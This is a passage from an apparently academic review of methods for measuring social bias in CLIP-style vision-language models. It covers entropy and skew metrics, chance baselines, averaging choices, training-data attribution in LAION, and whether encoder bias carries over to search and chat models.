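A harm rate also needs a baseline. The model has to choose a word from the list for every face, and half of the communion words are negative, so random choices would give a harm rate of about 50%. The 62% rate is therefore only about 12 points above chance. Adding harmless labels could lower the rate without changing the model, just as adding "child" lowered the rate of crime and non-human labels for young people in Agarwal and colleagues' test. Harm rates are comparable only between models that choose from the same list.

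The rate of crime labels and gender skew are easy to confuse. Al Sahili and colleagues write in their discussion that the large OpenCLIP model trained on two billion pairs had the highest rate of crime labels. In their FairFace results, however, that model has a rate of 3%, tied for the lowest of the six models, and the highest gender skew.

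## Whether word scores can be averaged to rank categories and models

So-B-IT gives each word a normalized entropy, averages these scores within a category and compares the averages across categories and models. Al Sahili and colleagues also average results over groups and word sets, but use a different measure. Very different patterns of bias can produce the same average, and a different way of averaging can change which model looks more biased.

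### What normalized entropy hides

The table gives the normalized entropy of some possible results for 100 retrieved faces.

| Groups | Faces retrieved | Normalized entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Two genders | 60–40 | 0.97 |
| Two genders | 70–30 | 0.88 |
| Two genders | 80–20 | 0.72 |
| Two genders | 90–10 | 0.47 |
| Seven races | None from one race, equal shares of the other six | 0.92 |
| Seven races | Half from one race, equal shares of the other six | 0.82 |

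The score hardly changes near an even split but falls quickly as the split becomes one-sided. Moving from 50–50 to 60–40 lowers it by 0.03, while moving from 80–20 to 90–10 lowers it by 0.25. With seven races, a model can leave one out completely and still score 0.92.

Averaging over words hides more, because a mild bias in every word can produce the same score as a severe bias in a few. A category scores 0.88 if every word splits the faces 70–30, but also if 78% of its words split them evenly and 22% split them 90–10. Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025), in *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, raise the same objection to averaging ratings of chatbot answers. A model that gets 0 out of 10 on half its answers and 10 on the rest has the same mean as one that always gets 5. They count the share of answers beyond a cutoff instead. An auditor could likewise count the words with splits more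 lopsided than 80–20, although any such cutoff is arbitrary.

Entropy doesn't depend on the direction of a skew, so opposite skews also look the same in an average. Suppose one model retrieves 90 women for "nurse" and 90 men for "mechanic", while another retrieves 90 men for both. Both models average 0.47, even though the first splits the jobs by gender and the second retrieves few women for either.

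The order of the faces makes no difference either. If the first 50 faces are women and the next 50 are men, the entropy is 1 at k = 100 and 0 at k = 50. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, proposed a measure for LinkedIn's recruiter search that takes order into account. At every position in the list, it compares the groups' shares so far with the desired shares, and gives early positions more weight. However, they point out that it cannot distinguish equal biases in opposite directions. It also cannot reach zero when more than one group should appear, because the first face always belongs to a single group.

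### How much of the shortfall is chance

Even if a model ignored race and gender, its top 100 faces would seldom split exactly evenly, so its average entropy would be slightly below 1. The size of this shortfall follows from how entropy behaves near an even split. With n groups whose shares are p₁ to pₙ:

H ≈ 1 − n / (2 ln n) × [(p₁ − 1/n)² + … + (pₙ − 1/n)²]

If a model draws k faces at random, the squared distances in the bracket add up to (1 − 1/n) / k on average. Multiplying the two terms gives:

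average shortfall ≈ (n − 1) / (2k ln n)

For k = 100, this is about 0.007 for two genders (1 / (200 × 0.693)) and about 0.015 for seven races (6 / (200 × 1.946)). FairFace's unequal group sizes lower the scores a little more, so random draws from its training split would average about 0.99 for gender and 0.98 for race.

The same correction is well known in other fields. Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022) compared six ways of estimating entropy from samples of language in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*. They also repeated a study of whether a noun's grammatical gender is related to the adjectives people use with it. The estimator they considered best for that test roughly halved the measured effect in Spanish and Portuguese. The problem is minor with seven groups and 100 faces, but it is worse in linguistics because a language has thousands of possible words, many of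 which never appear in a sample.

Chance therefore cannot explain a category average of 0.85. For single words, about one random draw in twenty from a balanced collection would score below 0.97, so about 19 words on a list of 374 would score that low even without bias.

### Why gender and race scores are not on one scale

The main obstacle to comparing gender with race is that the same kind of imbalance lowers entropy much more with two groups than with seven. The small difference in chance levels matters less. If one gender has twice its fair share, it has all the faces and the entropy is 0. If one race has twice its fair share and the other six divide the rest equally, the entropy is 0.97. If one group is missing and the others have equal shares, the entropy is 0 for gender and 0.92 for race. A model that scores 0.85 on both attributes is therefore not equally biased on both in any ordinary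 sense.

So-B-IT's scores can be used to compare a model's gender bias across word categories, because the number of gender groups is the same in each, but not to compare its gender bias with its racial bias.

Al Sahili and colleagues do make that comparison, using the relative gap between groups' labeling rates instead of entropy. They write that race skew "consistently exceeds" gender skew by a factor of two or more. But in averages of their published scores for crime, communion and agency words, race skew is at least twice gender skew in only five of the 12 combinations of model and image collection, and it is lower than gender skew in four. The two scores are also hard to compare because gender skew comes from one pair of groups and race skew is an average over many pairs.

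### Averaging over words or over categories

So-B-IT's published list has 405 entries in nine categories, including 166 for occupation and 14 for healthcare. If an auditor averages over all the entries to score a model, occupation has 41% of the weight and healthcare has 3%. If the auditor averages the nine category scores instead, each category has 11% of the weight, and a healthcare word counts about twelve times as much as an occupation word.

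This choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A is biased mainly on occupations and model B is moderately biased on everything.

| Model | Occupation | Each other category | Average over words | Average over categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

B looks fairer than A if the auditor averages over words, but less fair if the auditor averages over categories. Hamidieh and colleagues rank their four models by overall gender and racial bias but give no rule for combining the categories.

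An average over categories also depends on how the auditor divides the words. If So-B-IT's occupations were split into six kinds of labour, as Konavoor and colleagues split theirs, they would make up six of 14 equally weighted categories instead of one of nine. An average over words gives more weight to ideas that the list covers with several similar words. The crime list includes "burglar", "robber", "thief", "mugger" and "shoplifter", so one association between a group and stealing could count five times.

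Small categories also produce less certain scores. If the entropies of individual words have a standard deviation of 0.2, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.03 for a category of 166 words and ±0.10 for one of 14. These margins assume the words are a random sample of those the auditor could have chosen. Near-synonyms would make the true margins wider.

An overall average makes the most sense when the words are weighted to match an actual use. The operator of an image search engine could weight words by how often people search for them. An auditor without such information can report the categories separately.

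### Two measures called MaxSkew

Researchers use the name MaxSkew for two different calculations. The older one, used in the earlier examples, comes from Geyik and colleagues. It is the natural logarithm of the most over-represented group's share divided by its desired share. MinSkew is the same figure for the most under-represented group. In their example, 40% of the qualified candidates are men and 60% are women, but the top 100 results contain 20 men and 80 women. The skew is ln(0.2 / 0.4) = −0.69 for men and ln(0.8 / 0.6) = 0.29 for women, so MaxSkew is 0.29. (The paper gives −0.3 for men, which is the base-10 logarithm.)

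*They're All Doctors* (2024) sets the same desired share for every group, while Ramos and colleagues set it to each group's share of the image collection.

MaxSkew can stay low even when a group is missing from the results. If one of seven races is absent and the other six are equally common, MaxSkew is only ln(7/6) = 0.15. MinSkew would show the absence, but it would require the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity, so the auditor has to adjust the formula.

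This version has different limits for gender and race, as entropy does. With equal desired shares, the highest possible value is ln 2 = 0.69 for two genders and ln 7 = 1.95 for seven races. Berg and colleagues' score for CLIP is higher for race (0.549) than for gender (0.233), but it is a smaller share of its limit (28% versus 34%). Chance levels also differ. If a model ranked faces at random, MaxSkew over the top 1,000 would average about 0.03 for gender and 0.11 for race.

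The second version, Al Sahili and colleagues' relative gap, is the higher labeling rate divided by the lower one, minus 1. For race, it is an average over pairs of groups, not the maximum its name suggests.

Skew is a relative gap, so the same difference in percentage points produces a larger skew when the label is rarer. Rates of 50% and 54% give a skew of 0.08, rates of 8% and 12% give 0.5, and rates of 1% and 5% give 4. If one group never receives the label, the formula divides by zero. The result also changes if we count the people who do not receive the label. For rates of 8% and 12%, the unlabeled shares are 92% and 88%, which give a skew of 0.05.

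This affects the ranking of the six models that Al Sahili and colleagues tested. The table gives each model's gender skew for crime labels on FairFace and the overall share of portraits given such a label. The last two columns are calculated from these figures, assuming that half the portraits show women and that the skew and the overall share cover the same labels.

| Model, encoder and training pairs | Gender skew | Portraits with a crime label | Estimated rates for the two genders | Gap in percentage points |
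|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP B/32, 400 million | 1.19 | 8% | 5.0% and 11.0% | 6.0 |
| CLIP L/14, 400 million | 0.23 | 13% | 11.7% and 14.3% | 2.7 |
| OpenCLIP B/32, 400 million | 0.45 | 6% | 4.9% and 7.1% | 2.2 |
| OpenCLIP B/32, 2 billion | 1.07 | 5% | 3.3% and 6.7% | 3.5 |
| OpenCLIP L/14, 400 million | 2.18 | 3% | 1.4% and 4.6% | 3.1 |
| OpenCLIP L/14, 2 billion | 2.65 | 3% | 1.3% and 4.7% | 3.4 |

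The large OpenCLIP model trained on two billion pairs has the highest skew, but the smaller CLIP model has by far the largest gap in percentage points. Rounding in the published rates could change the order of the models in the middle, but not which one has the largest gap. The skew ratio helps show whether a rare accusation falls mainly on one group, while the gap shows how many more people in that group receive it. Publishing the rates lets readers calculate both.

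For race, one group with a very low rate can dominate the average. In Agarwal and colleagues' early test of CLIP, crime-label rates ranged from 1.3% for East Asian faces to 24.9% for white faces. Applying Al Sahili and colleagues' formula to those rates gives a race skew of 4.5. Three quarters of that comes from the six pairs that include East Asian people, and without them the skew is 1.5.

### Does a larger model have less bias?

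Al Sahili and colleagues wanted to separate the effects of image encoder size, the amount of training data and its source. They compared the smaller B/32 encoder with the larger L/14, 400 million training pairs with two billion, and OpenAI's private data with the public LAION collection. All the models were trained with the same kind of contrastive objective. CLIP is available only in versions trained on 400 million pairs, so they could compare amounts of data only within OpenCLIP.

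The paper's abstract reports that a larger encoder reduces gender skew in CLIP and increases both gender and race skew in OpenCLIP. The paper's table of differences can't be used to check this, because the rows for OpenCLIP with 400 million pairs repeat CLIP's figures and the rows for two billion pairs contain the differences for 400 million. The table below instead uses the scores published for each model, with the smaller encoder first.

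| Photographs, model and training pairs | Crime | Communion | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace, CLIP, 400 million | 1.19 → 0.23 | 0.04 → 0.15 | 0.15 → 0.20 |
| PATA, CLIP, 400 million | 1.09 → 0.20 | 0.20 → 0.06 | 0.16 → 0.17 |
| FairFace, OpenCLIP, 400 million | 0.45 → 2.18 | 0.50 → 0.84 | 0.02 → 0.35 |
| FairFace, OpenCLIP, 2 billion | 1.07 → 2.65 | 0.34 → 0.63 | 0.09 → 0.36 |
| PATA, OpenCLIP, 400 million | 1.86 → 3.10 | 0.31 → 0.05 | 0.07 → 0.28 |
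| PATA, OpenCLIP, 2 billion | 1.98 → 1.24 | 0.06 → 0.36 | 0.09 → 0.12 |

On FairFace, the larger CLIP model has much less gender skew than the smaller one for crime words but more for communion and agency words. The average skew across the three word sets falls from 0.46 to 0.19 only because of the crime words. On PATA, communion skew also falls, but crime words still account for 87% of the total reduction.

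Crime has this influence partly because its labels are rare, which allows larger ratios. Converting the FairFace scores to percentage points, with the same assumptions as before, reverses the conclusion. From the smaller to the larger CLIP model, the gap falls from 6.0 to 2.7 points for crime but rises from 2.4 to 7.7 for communion and from 2.1 to 3.6 for agency. The average rises from 3.5 to 4.7 points. Whether the larger model has less gender bias on FairFace depends on the scale.

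The finding that larger OpenCLIP models have more gender skew is more robust. It holds in 10 of the 12 comparisons in the table, including all 6 on FairFace. Race skew rises with encoder size in 8 of the 12, falls in 2 and stays the same in 2.

When CLIP's encoder grows, its race skew for crime words rises from 1.81 to 5.28 on FairFace and falls from 3.59 to 1.54 on PATA. Al Sahili and colleagues nevertheless describe CLIP's race skew as roughly unchanged. Averaging over both collections would hide these large changes because they go in opposite directions.

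The evidence that more training data increases bias is weaker. According to the paper's discussion, "every measured bias metric moves in the wrong direction" when OpenCLIP's training data grows from 400 million to two billion pairs. But in the published scores, skew rises in 14 of 24 comparisons and falls in ten. It rises in six of the eight comparisons for crime words but in only three of the eight for communion words.

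Comparing CLIP with OpenCLIP tests the effect of the data source, because the models compared have equal encoders and 400 million training pairs each. OpenCLIP has more gender skew in eight of 12 comparisons. It has more race skew in five, less in six, and the same amount in one. With only two sources, the comparison can't show which feature of the data caused a difference. Ghate and colleagues studied 131 models and found that the choice of training dataset was the strongest predictor of bias and that architecture mattered very little.

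### Do rankings hold for other photographs?

Ramos and colleagues' comparison of 29 CLIP models shows how much a ranking depends on the kind of photograph. They used each model's embeddings to sort PHASE's everyday images into six clusters. They matched the clusters across models and kept the five sets of at least 100 images that all the models had grouped together. They named the sets watermarked, sports, music, walking and guitars after looking at the images.

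Ramos and colleagues used captions instead of probe words in this test. They measured how often each model ranked an image's own caption among its five best matches, and counted differences in this rate between groups as bias. They then ranked the models by bias on the whole collection and on each set. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

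| Set of images | Gender | Skin tone |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarked | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Music | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Walking | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Sports | −0.01 | −0.08 |
| Guitars | −0.12 | not available |

Only the correlations for watermarked images were statistically significant.

Some of the disagreement could be noise. Suppose a set has 50 images of women and 50 of men, and a model has a 50% chance of finding the right caption for each image. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about ten percentage points between the genders. If the models' true gaps differ by less than that, their ranking on the set will be close to random. Ranking the models on random sets of the same size would test this. If those rankings matched the overall one much better than the rankings for sports and guitars did, the type of photograph would be the more likely explanation.

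Al Sahili and colleagues' results raise the same concern for word associations. Across six models, the rank correlation between FairFace and PATA for gender skew on crime words is 0.37, and that is too few models to distinguish this correlation from no relationship.

### Why measures of disparity tend to be too high

Random differences between groups push up any measure that ignores direction, including JSD and TVD. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) studied six common summaries of how much a model's performance varies across groups, including the gap between the best and worst groups, the ratio between them and the variance. All six overestimated the true differences in simulations.

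The variance has a simple formula. If Yₖ is the observed rate for group k and σₖ² is the sampling variance of that rate:

average observed variance = true variance between groups + mean of σₖ²

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% for each of 100 groups of 50 people. The true variance between groups is zero, but the observed variance will average 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032, which corresponds to a standard deviation of almost six percentage points.

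Dividing the same people into more groups makes each group smaller and raises the error. An attribute with many groups can therefore look more biased than one with few, even when the true differences are the same. An audit that moves from two genders to 14 combinations of race and gender has this problem.

Lum and colleagues correct the estimate by subtracting the mean sampling variance. For rates such as accuracy or the share of faces with a crime label, this requires only the rates and the group sizes. Intervals calculated with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the existing data, need a second correction because resampling adds to the random differences between groups already in the data. In 1,000 simulations where all groups had equal accuracy, ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals never included the true value. With the second correction, they included it more than 99%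 of the time.

They also tested a model that predicts income from US census data. Judged by the ordinary intervals, its success in identifying high earners appeared to vary by race and age. After the correction, the data were compatible with no variation.

Very small groups have the greatest effect on measures that compare the two most extreme groups. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) gives an example from COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending. The gap in error rates between the most and least favoured groups was 1.000, the largest possible. Excluding the groups with fewer than 30 test records, which together held only eight of the 1,235 records, reduced the gap to 0.296.

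Dropping small groups makes the score more stable, but then nobody checks how the model treats their members, which Lum and colleagues warn could marginalise them further. Bootstrap resampling does not solve the problem either, because its intervals are unreliable for extremely small samples (*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, 2025). An auditor can still publish the counts for these groups and say that the groups are too small to support a conclusion.

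### Resampling faces and swapping labels

Konavoor and colleagues' study of gender and kinds of labour shows how to measure the uncertainty in an audit's results. The study used 110 faces labeled male and 110 labeled female. It scored each statement about a job or activity as its mean match with the male faces minus its mean match with the female faces.

To get an interval for one statement, they resampled the male and female faces with replacement 1,000 times and took the middle 95% of the resulting scores. For a category, they resampled the statements instead, which shows how much the average depends on the choice of statements but leaves out the uncertainty from the faces. Resampling both at once would include both sources of error.

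Adding statements cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from the sample of faces, because every statement uses the same 220 faces. If several of the male faces happen to have glasses, they may be a better match for all three of "researcher", "professor" and "accountant".

The label-swap test accounts for this. Konavoor and colleagues pooled all the faces, divided them at random into two groups of 110 and recalculated the scores, ignoring their direction. Because the groups were formed without regard to gender, the average size of these scores shows how large the scores would be by chance.

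| Model | Average bias with random labels | Average bias with the real labels | Real divided by random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 2.00 |
| ViT-L/14 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 1.95 |
| RN50 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 1.85 |
| RN101 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 1.84 |

Chance alone would give scores about half as large as those observed. Because the squares of independent effects add, removing the chance component lowers the scores by less than half. For ViT-B/32, the score falls from 0.42 to about √(0.42² − 0.21²) = 0.36.

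The ratios are above 1, but the paper does not report the usual test of significance, which is how often random labels produced a score as high as the real one. It also gives no intervals for the differences between models, so ratios of 2.00 and 1.84 do not establish that one model is more biased than the other. The errors in the study's category intervals, described earlier, are another reason for caution about its figures, though not about the method.

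So-B-IT could use the same test. An auditor would shuffle the gender or race labels among FairFace's images and recalculate every category score, keeping each word's top 100 faces unchanged. Repeating this 1,000 times would give the range of scores expected by chance for each category, reflecting both the overlap between words and the unequal group sizes.

### Can one audit rank models?

Even an accurate score on one test may not predict a model's rank on another. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) ran ten text-only tests of occupational gender bias on ten language models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Eight tests detected bias, and the models nearly always gave neutral answers on the other two.

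The eight tests did not agree on which models were most biased. Guey and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical. W was 0.07, below the average of 0.12 for random rankings. With nine models left in the comparison, the study could have missed weak agreement but not strong agreement.

They also tested whether each audit ranked the models consistently. They split its questions into two halves, ranked the models on each half and calculated a reliability score, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly. The two most reliable audits scored only 0.57 and 0.56, and several scored around zero. One possible reason is that the models were too similar to rank.

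Guey and colleagues therefore added six older or smaller models with a wider range of abilities. Some tests became more consistent, with one test's consistency rising from 0.39 to 0.71, but the tests still agreed with each other no better than chance. They conclude that the tests probably measure different things. For example, most models favoured women in forced-choice hiring questions but tended to follow the usual stereotypes in free writing.

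The same calculation can be applied to Al Sahili and colleagues' three sets of words, each of which ranks six models by gender skew. Kendall's W is 0.70 on FairFace and 0.09 on PATA, compared with an average of 0.33 for three random rankings. The three rankings are fairly similar for FairFace's cropped faces but not for PATA's photographs with backgrounds. Six models are too few to show whether this difference would hold more generally.

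Hamidieh and colleagues could test So-B-IT's rankings by splitting each category's words in half and comparing the model rankings from the two halves. But with only four models, two random rankings would be identical one time in 24, so a convincing test would need more models.

### What to report with a category score

A category score is useful if readers can also see what went into it and how uncertain it is. The table gives an invented example of what an auditor could publish for gender bias in one model's occupation category.

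| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Words and weights | 161 occupations with equal weight, after removing five that name a gender |
| Average and interval | Entropy 0.80, with a 95% interval of 0.77 to 0.83 from resampling words and faces |
| Chance level | 0.99, from shuffling the gender labels |
| Spread | 48 words more lopsided than 80–20 |
| Direction | Of those 48, 31 retrieved mostly men and 17 mostly women |
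| Counts | The number of women and men retrieved for every word |
| Comparison with a second model | 0.04 lower on the same words and faces, with an interval of 0.01 to 0.07 |
| Consistency | Lower than the second model on both halves of the word list and on a second image collection |

Comparing two models word by word on the same faces is more precise than comparing two separate averages, because a word like "nurse" may be skewed in both models. The counts let readers apply another baseline, regroup the words or calculate MaxSkew.

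None of this gives a score at which bias becomes unacceptable. Raj and colleagues decline to set one for VIGNETTE, their benchmark of paired pictures, because the same score can mean different things. They point out that a score showing that a model chooses Black people less often than white people may indicate racial bias, while an equal score for teenagers may not mean the same thing.

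## Whether association scores reflect training data and predict later behaviour

An association score describes a single model. OpenCLIP, for example, matches "terrorist" more closely with Middle Eastern faces than with others. Auditors often infer from such a score that the model learned the association from its training data and that systems built on the model will reproduce it. Researchers have tested both inferences.

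### Pronouns in LAION-400M captions

Hamidieh and colleagues looked for the source of OpenCLIP's gender stereotypes in LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images. For each of seven occupations where they had found gender stereotyping, they took the captions that contained the occupation and at least one gendered pronoun, such as "he" or "her".

| Occupation in the caption | Pictures | Female pronouns | Male pronouns |
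|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 11,939 | 25.8% | 74.2% |
| Porter | 2,784 | 32.1% | 67.9% |
| Farmer | 11,493 | 32.6% | 67.4% |
| Assistant | 12,423 | 43.6% | 56.4% |
| Housekeeper | 787 | 65.7% | 34.3% |
| Nurse | 18,742 | 69.0% | 31.0% |
| Maid | 6,917 | 72.1% | 27.9% |

Hamidieh and colleagues conclude only that CLIP "may have learnt" its biases this way, and the counts do not support a stronger claim. The OpenCLIP model they audited was trained on LAION-2B, which is larger than the collection used for the counts, although the two probably contain similar material. A pronoun in a caption can also refer to someone other than the person the word describes, as in "a nurse helps a patient to his feet". The model stereotypes all seven words, so the table cannot show whether words without a stereotype have more balanced captions.

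The gender split in the captions is no more uneven than in the American workforce figures given earlier. Women are 87% of registered nurses but 69% of the captions for "nurse", and their share of the captions for "CEO" is close to the 27% of American CEOs who were women in the older comparison. Pronouns also don't indicate race, so they cannot explain why OpenCLIP links "homemaker" to Indian women.

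### Labeling the people in the pictures

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues examined the pictures as well as the captions, using AI models to label almost 200 million people in 107.5 million pictures.

A detection program first drew a box around each person. The boxes were fully correct in 82.5% of 200 pictures checked by hand. The researchers dropped boxes under 30 pixels wide or high because gender labels became unreliable at that size. Three chat-type models then labeled three million boxes by gender as female, male, mixed or unclear. The researchers selected 100,000 boxes, nearly all given the same label by all three models, and used most of them to train a classifier that labeled the rest of the collection.

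For race, they started with pictures whose captions contained a country name or a word for an ethnic group. They kept a person only if all three models chose the group that the caption suggested. All three did so for 33.5% of the people in the "Black" sample but only 2.7% of those in the "Latino" sample, another sign that the Latino category is hard to recognise from appearance.

The gender classifier labeled 97% of the held-out test boxes correctly, and the race classifier 87%. These figures overstate accuracy, because the test boxes were mostly ones on which the three models had agreed. A better check used 648 pictures labeled by two people. The classifier's agreement with them averaged a kappa of 0.638, compared with 0.654 between the two people. The classifier's labels are therefore about as consistent as human labels, but human labels for race are not very consistent.

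Men made up 42% of the people and women 35%, with the rest mixed or unclear. Among those with a clear gender, about 55% were men, so the 56.4% male share of captions for "assistant" may simply reflect the larger number of men in the collection. White people were about four times as common as Black people, the next largest group, but race was unclear in more than half of the boxes.

Girrbach and colleagues also searched the captions for 63 crime words adapted from So-B-IT's list. The table shows how each group's share of the pictures captioned with these words differed from its share of the whole collection.

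| Group | Change in share |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

If Middle Eastern people were 2% of the whole collection, for example, they would be about 6% of the people pictured with crime words. This fits OpenCLIP's link between "terrorist" and Middle Eastern men. However, the person in a picture captioned "arrest" may be a police officer, a victim or an actor. The race classifier's input also included clothes and some background, so it could have learned to associate military dress with the Middle East, which would exaggerate the link between Middle Eastern people and crime words.

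### How much of a model's bias the data predict

With these labels, Girrbach and colleagues could compare the data with the model word by word. For each word, they took the pictures that had it in the caption and showed only women or only men, and calculated the share showing women. They then scored the word in a CLIP model trained on the same dataset, LAION-400M, using the formula for So-B-IT's C-ASC to compare pictures of women with pictures of men. They used 2,261 social roles and occupations from an earlier study of image search, and 356 words from So-B-IT.

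For the social roles, the correlation between the two numbers was 0.84 when the model was tested on faces and bodies from LAION-400M, and 0.75 and 0.80 with two other sets of pictures. A straight line therefore accounts for 57% to 71% of the variation between words (R² of 0.57 to 0.71). Results were similar across 12 CLIP models and for two versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on related data.

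The paper summarises this as data predicting "60–70% of gender bias", which is easy to misread. R² measures how well the data predict which words lean further towards women or men than others, not how strongly the model leans overall. If a model doubled every imbalance in its data, a straight line would still fit perfectly and R² would be 1, even though half of the model's bias would be amplification. The fit also did not capture that words that appeared equally often with women and men tended to lean towards men in CLIP.

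The gender classifier may have raised the correlation slightly. Girrbach and colleagues noticed that it sometimes assigned gender based on clothing when a person was mostly hidden, and CLIP may rely on the same cue.

The training data predicted the model's associations less well for So-B-IT's words than for the social roles. Girrbach and colleagues suggest this is because general adjectives often appear in captions unrelated to people. Nearly all of 59 crime words were associated more with men in both the data and the model, but the data poorly predicted which words had the strongest association. The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions containing the words were paired with pictures of non-white people. No measurement yet links So-B-IT's most striking racial findings to the training data.

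### What happens when the data change

A correlation cannot show what a model would have learned from different data. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of changing the data directly by training more than 150 CLIP models, each on a billion image-text pairs. They trained some on the original data and others on a version they had balanced to remove the correlation between gender and occupation.

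Balancing the training data weakened the models' associations between gender and occupation on three collections of photographs, including FairFace. Training longer on the original data strengthened them. For models that switched between the original and balanced data during training, bias depended on how much of the training used balanced data, regardless of which came first. This is good evidence that the data cause at least part of the bias.

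Balancing the training data did not remove the association between gender and occupation. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues suggest that it can persist through indirect links. Even if half the pilots in the data are women, a cockpit looks like other machinery, which may appear with men elsewhere. They tried to block these links by also balancing words like "computer" and "briefcase", but this left more occupation bias than balancing occupations alone. They think the balancing method could not satisfy all the constraints at once. Indirect links could also explain some of the variation that Girrbach and colleagues could not predict from captions.

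The way developers select training data may add bias. Ghate and colleagues compared 131 models and found more bias in those trained on data filtered to improve accuracy, especially when a neural network did the filtering. LAION-400M's creators used CLIP to discard pairs whose picture and text matched poorly. If CLIP matches the word "nurse" less well to pictures of male nurses than to pictures of female nurses, this filter would have discarded a larger share of the men's pictures and made the dataset more lopsided than the web pages it came from. None of these studies measured the size of this effect.

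### Do association scores predict search results?

Hamidieh and colleagues argue that their findings matter beyond CLIP because other systems contain parts of CLIP. LLaVA, for instance, joins CLIP's vision encoder to a language model. They warn of harm in criminal justice, healthcare and employment, but did not test any system built on CLIP.

The simplest later use is search, which uses the model's embeddings unchanged. In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues tested search with two versions of CLIP and BLIP-2 across six groups: Asian, Black and white women and men.

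In one test, they took 1,000 pictures of Black women and scored how much closer each was to 25 positive words than to 25 negative ones. They then retrieved the 500 words closest to each picture, out of about 20,000, and averaged human ratings of how positive those words were. Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between the two scores across the pictures. The table gives the average correlation for this test and three others.

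| Query | Items retrieved | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | Positive and negative words | 0.81 |
| Names of groups | Positive and negative pictures | 0.78 |
| Positive and negative pictures | Names of groups | 0.91 |
| Positive and negative words | Faces | 0.78 |

With baseline tests, there were 114 correlations, averaging 0.83, though some were much lower. When BLIP-2 retrieved pictures for group names, the correlation was 0.51 for Asian men and 0.53 for Black men, compared with 0.86 for white women.

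A high correlation is unsurprising, because the association score and the search results come from the same cosine similarities. A face that is closer to "kind" and "happy" than to "cruel" and "rude" will usually retrieve other positive words too. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues reply that the differences between groups show that the relationship is not trivial, but acknowledge that their design does not fully establish cause. The result is still useful to auditors because the last row of the table resembles a comparison between So-B-IT's association score and its retrieval count, so these two measures usually indicate bias in the same direction.

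These correlations are across pictures or words within a single model, so they cannot show whether models with higher association scores also return more biased search results.

### Do they predict a chat model's answers?

Ramos and colleagues made that comparison between models, and for systems that do more than search. From 29 CLIP models, they chose ten with similar general accuracy but different amounts of bias, and joined each to the same language model, Phi-3, to make a chat-type model. They kept CLIP and Phi-3 frozen and trained only a small network between them, first on 558,000 captioned pictures and then on questions and instructions with answers. This training used the same data and settings for all ten models, so any consistent difference between them should come from the CLIP model.

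They measured CLIP's bias using MaxSkew on FairFace and gaps between groups in how often CLIP found a picture's own caption. For the finished models, they measured gaps in answer accuracy and caption quality, how far a person's gender or skin tone influenced the answers, and how easily a program could guess those attributes from the captions.

None of the 28 correlations tested between bias in CLIP and bias in the finished model was statistically significant, and most were weak. The strongest was 0.61, between ethnicity bias in CLIP and skin-tone bias in the finished model, with a p-value of 0.06. Even if there were no link, 28 independent tests would produce at least one p-value of 0.06 or lower about four times in five, so this result is no evidence of transfer.

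It is not evidence against transfer either. With ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant. A study of this size would miss a true correlation of 0.5 about seven times in ten, and detecting one reliably would take about 30 models. The margin of error around 0.61 runs from roughly zero to 0.9. The many weak results make a strong link across all tasks and attributes unlikely, but they don't rule out a moderate link, or a strong one in a few cases.

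Several of the tests also compared different kinds of bias. If a CLIP model links "criminal" to one group, a chat model built on it may still answer ordinary questions as accurately for that group as for others.

### Did the ten models become alike?

Ramos and colleagues attribute the weak correlations to convergence. The network between CLIP and Phi-3 has to translate every CLIP model's embeddings into a form that Phi-3 can use. They argue that this makes the ten models nearly identical, so CLIP's original bias becomes "largely irrelevant".

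To test this, they calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of pictures in a collection, which gave a list of similarities for each model. They then calculated the cosine similarity between the models' lists, which rose on average from 0.940 before the new training to 0.994 after it.

That measure can be high even when models disagree about which pictures are most alike. Suppose one model gives the three pairs among three pictures similarities of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.85, and another gives them 0.90, 0.80 and 0.85. The models rank the pairs differently, but the similarity between their lists is 0.995 because all the numbers are large and positive. The rise to 0.994 could therefore mean that the models came to agree, or only that training raised the similarity of all pictures in every model. Comparing how the models rank the pairs would help to distinguish these explanations.

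Even if the models converged, they could still be biased. All ten CLIP models might link "nurse" to women about equally strongly, and all ten chat models might inherit the link. The correlation between the stages would then be close to zero, because correlation depends on differences between models.

The two sets of results are compatible. Search uses CLIP's embeddings unchanged, so their associations show up in the search results. A chat model passes the embeddings through a newly trained network and then a language model, either of which could weaken an association or add another. Ramos and colleagues cite earlier work that also found the later training important. Wang and Russakovsky, for example, found that a vision model's original bias affected its later behaviour only when the later training data were scarce or biased.

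### Bias from the encoder or from the language model

A chat model could call a woman in scrubs a nurse because its vision encoder places her picture close to "nurse", or because the encoder encodes only a woman in scrubs and the language model adds the stereotype. An association score for the encoder would help predict the first kind of mistake but not the second.

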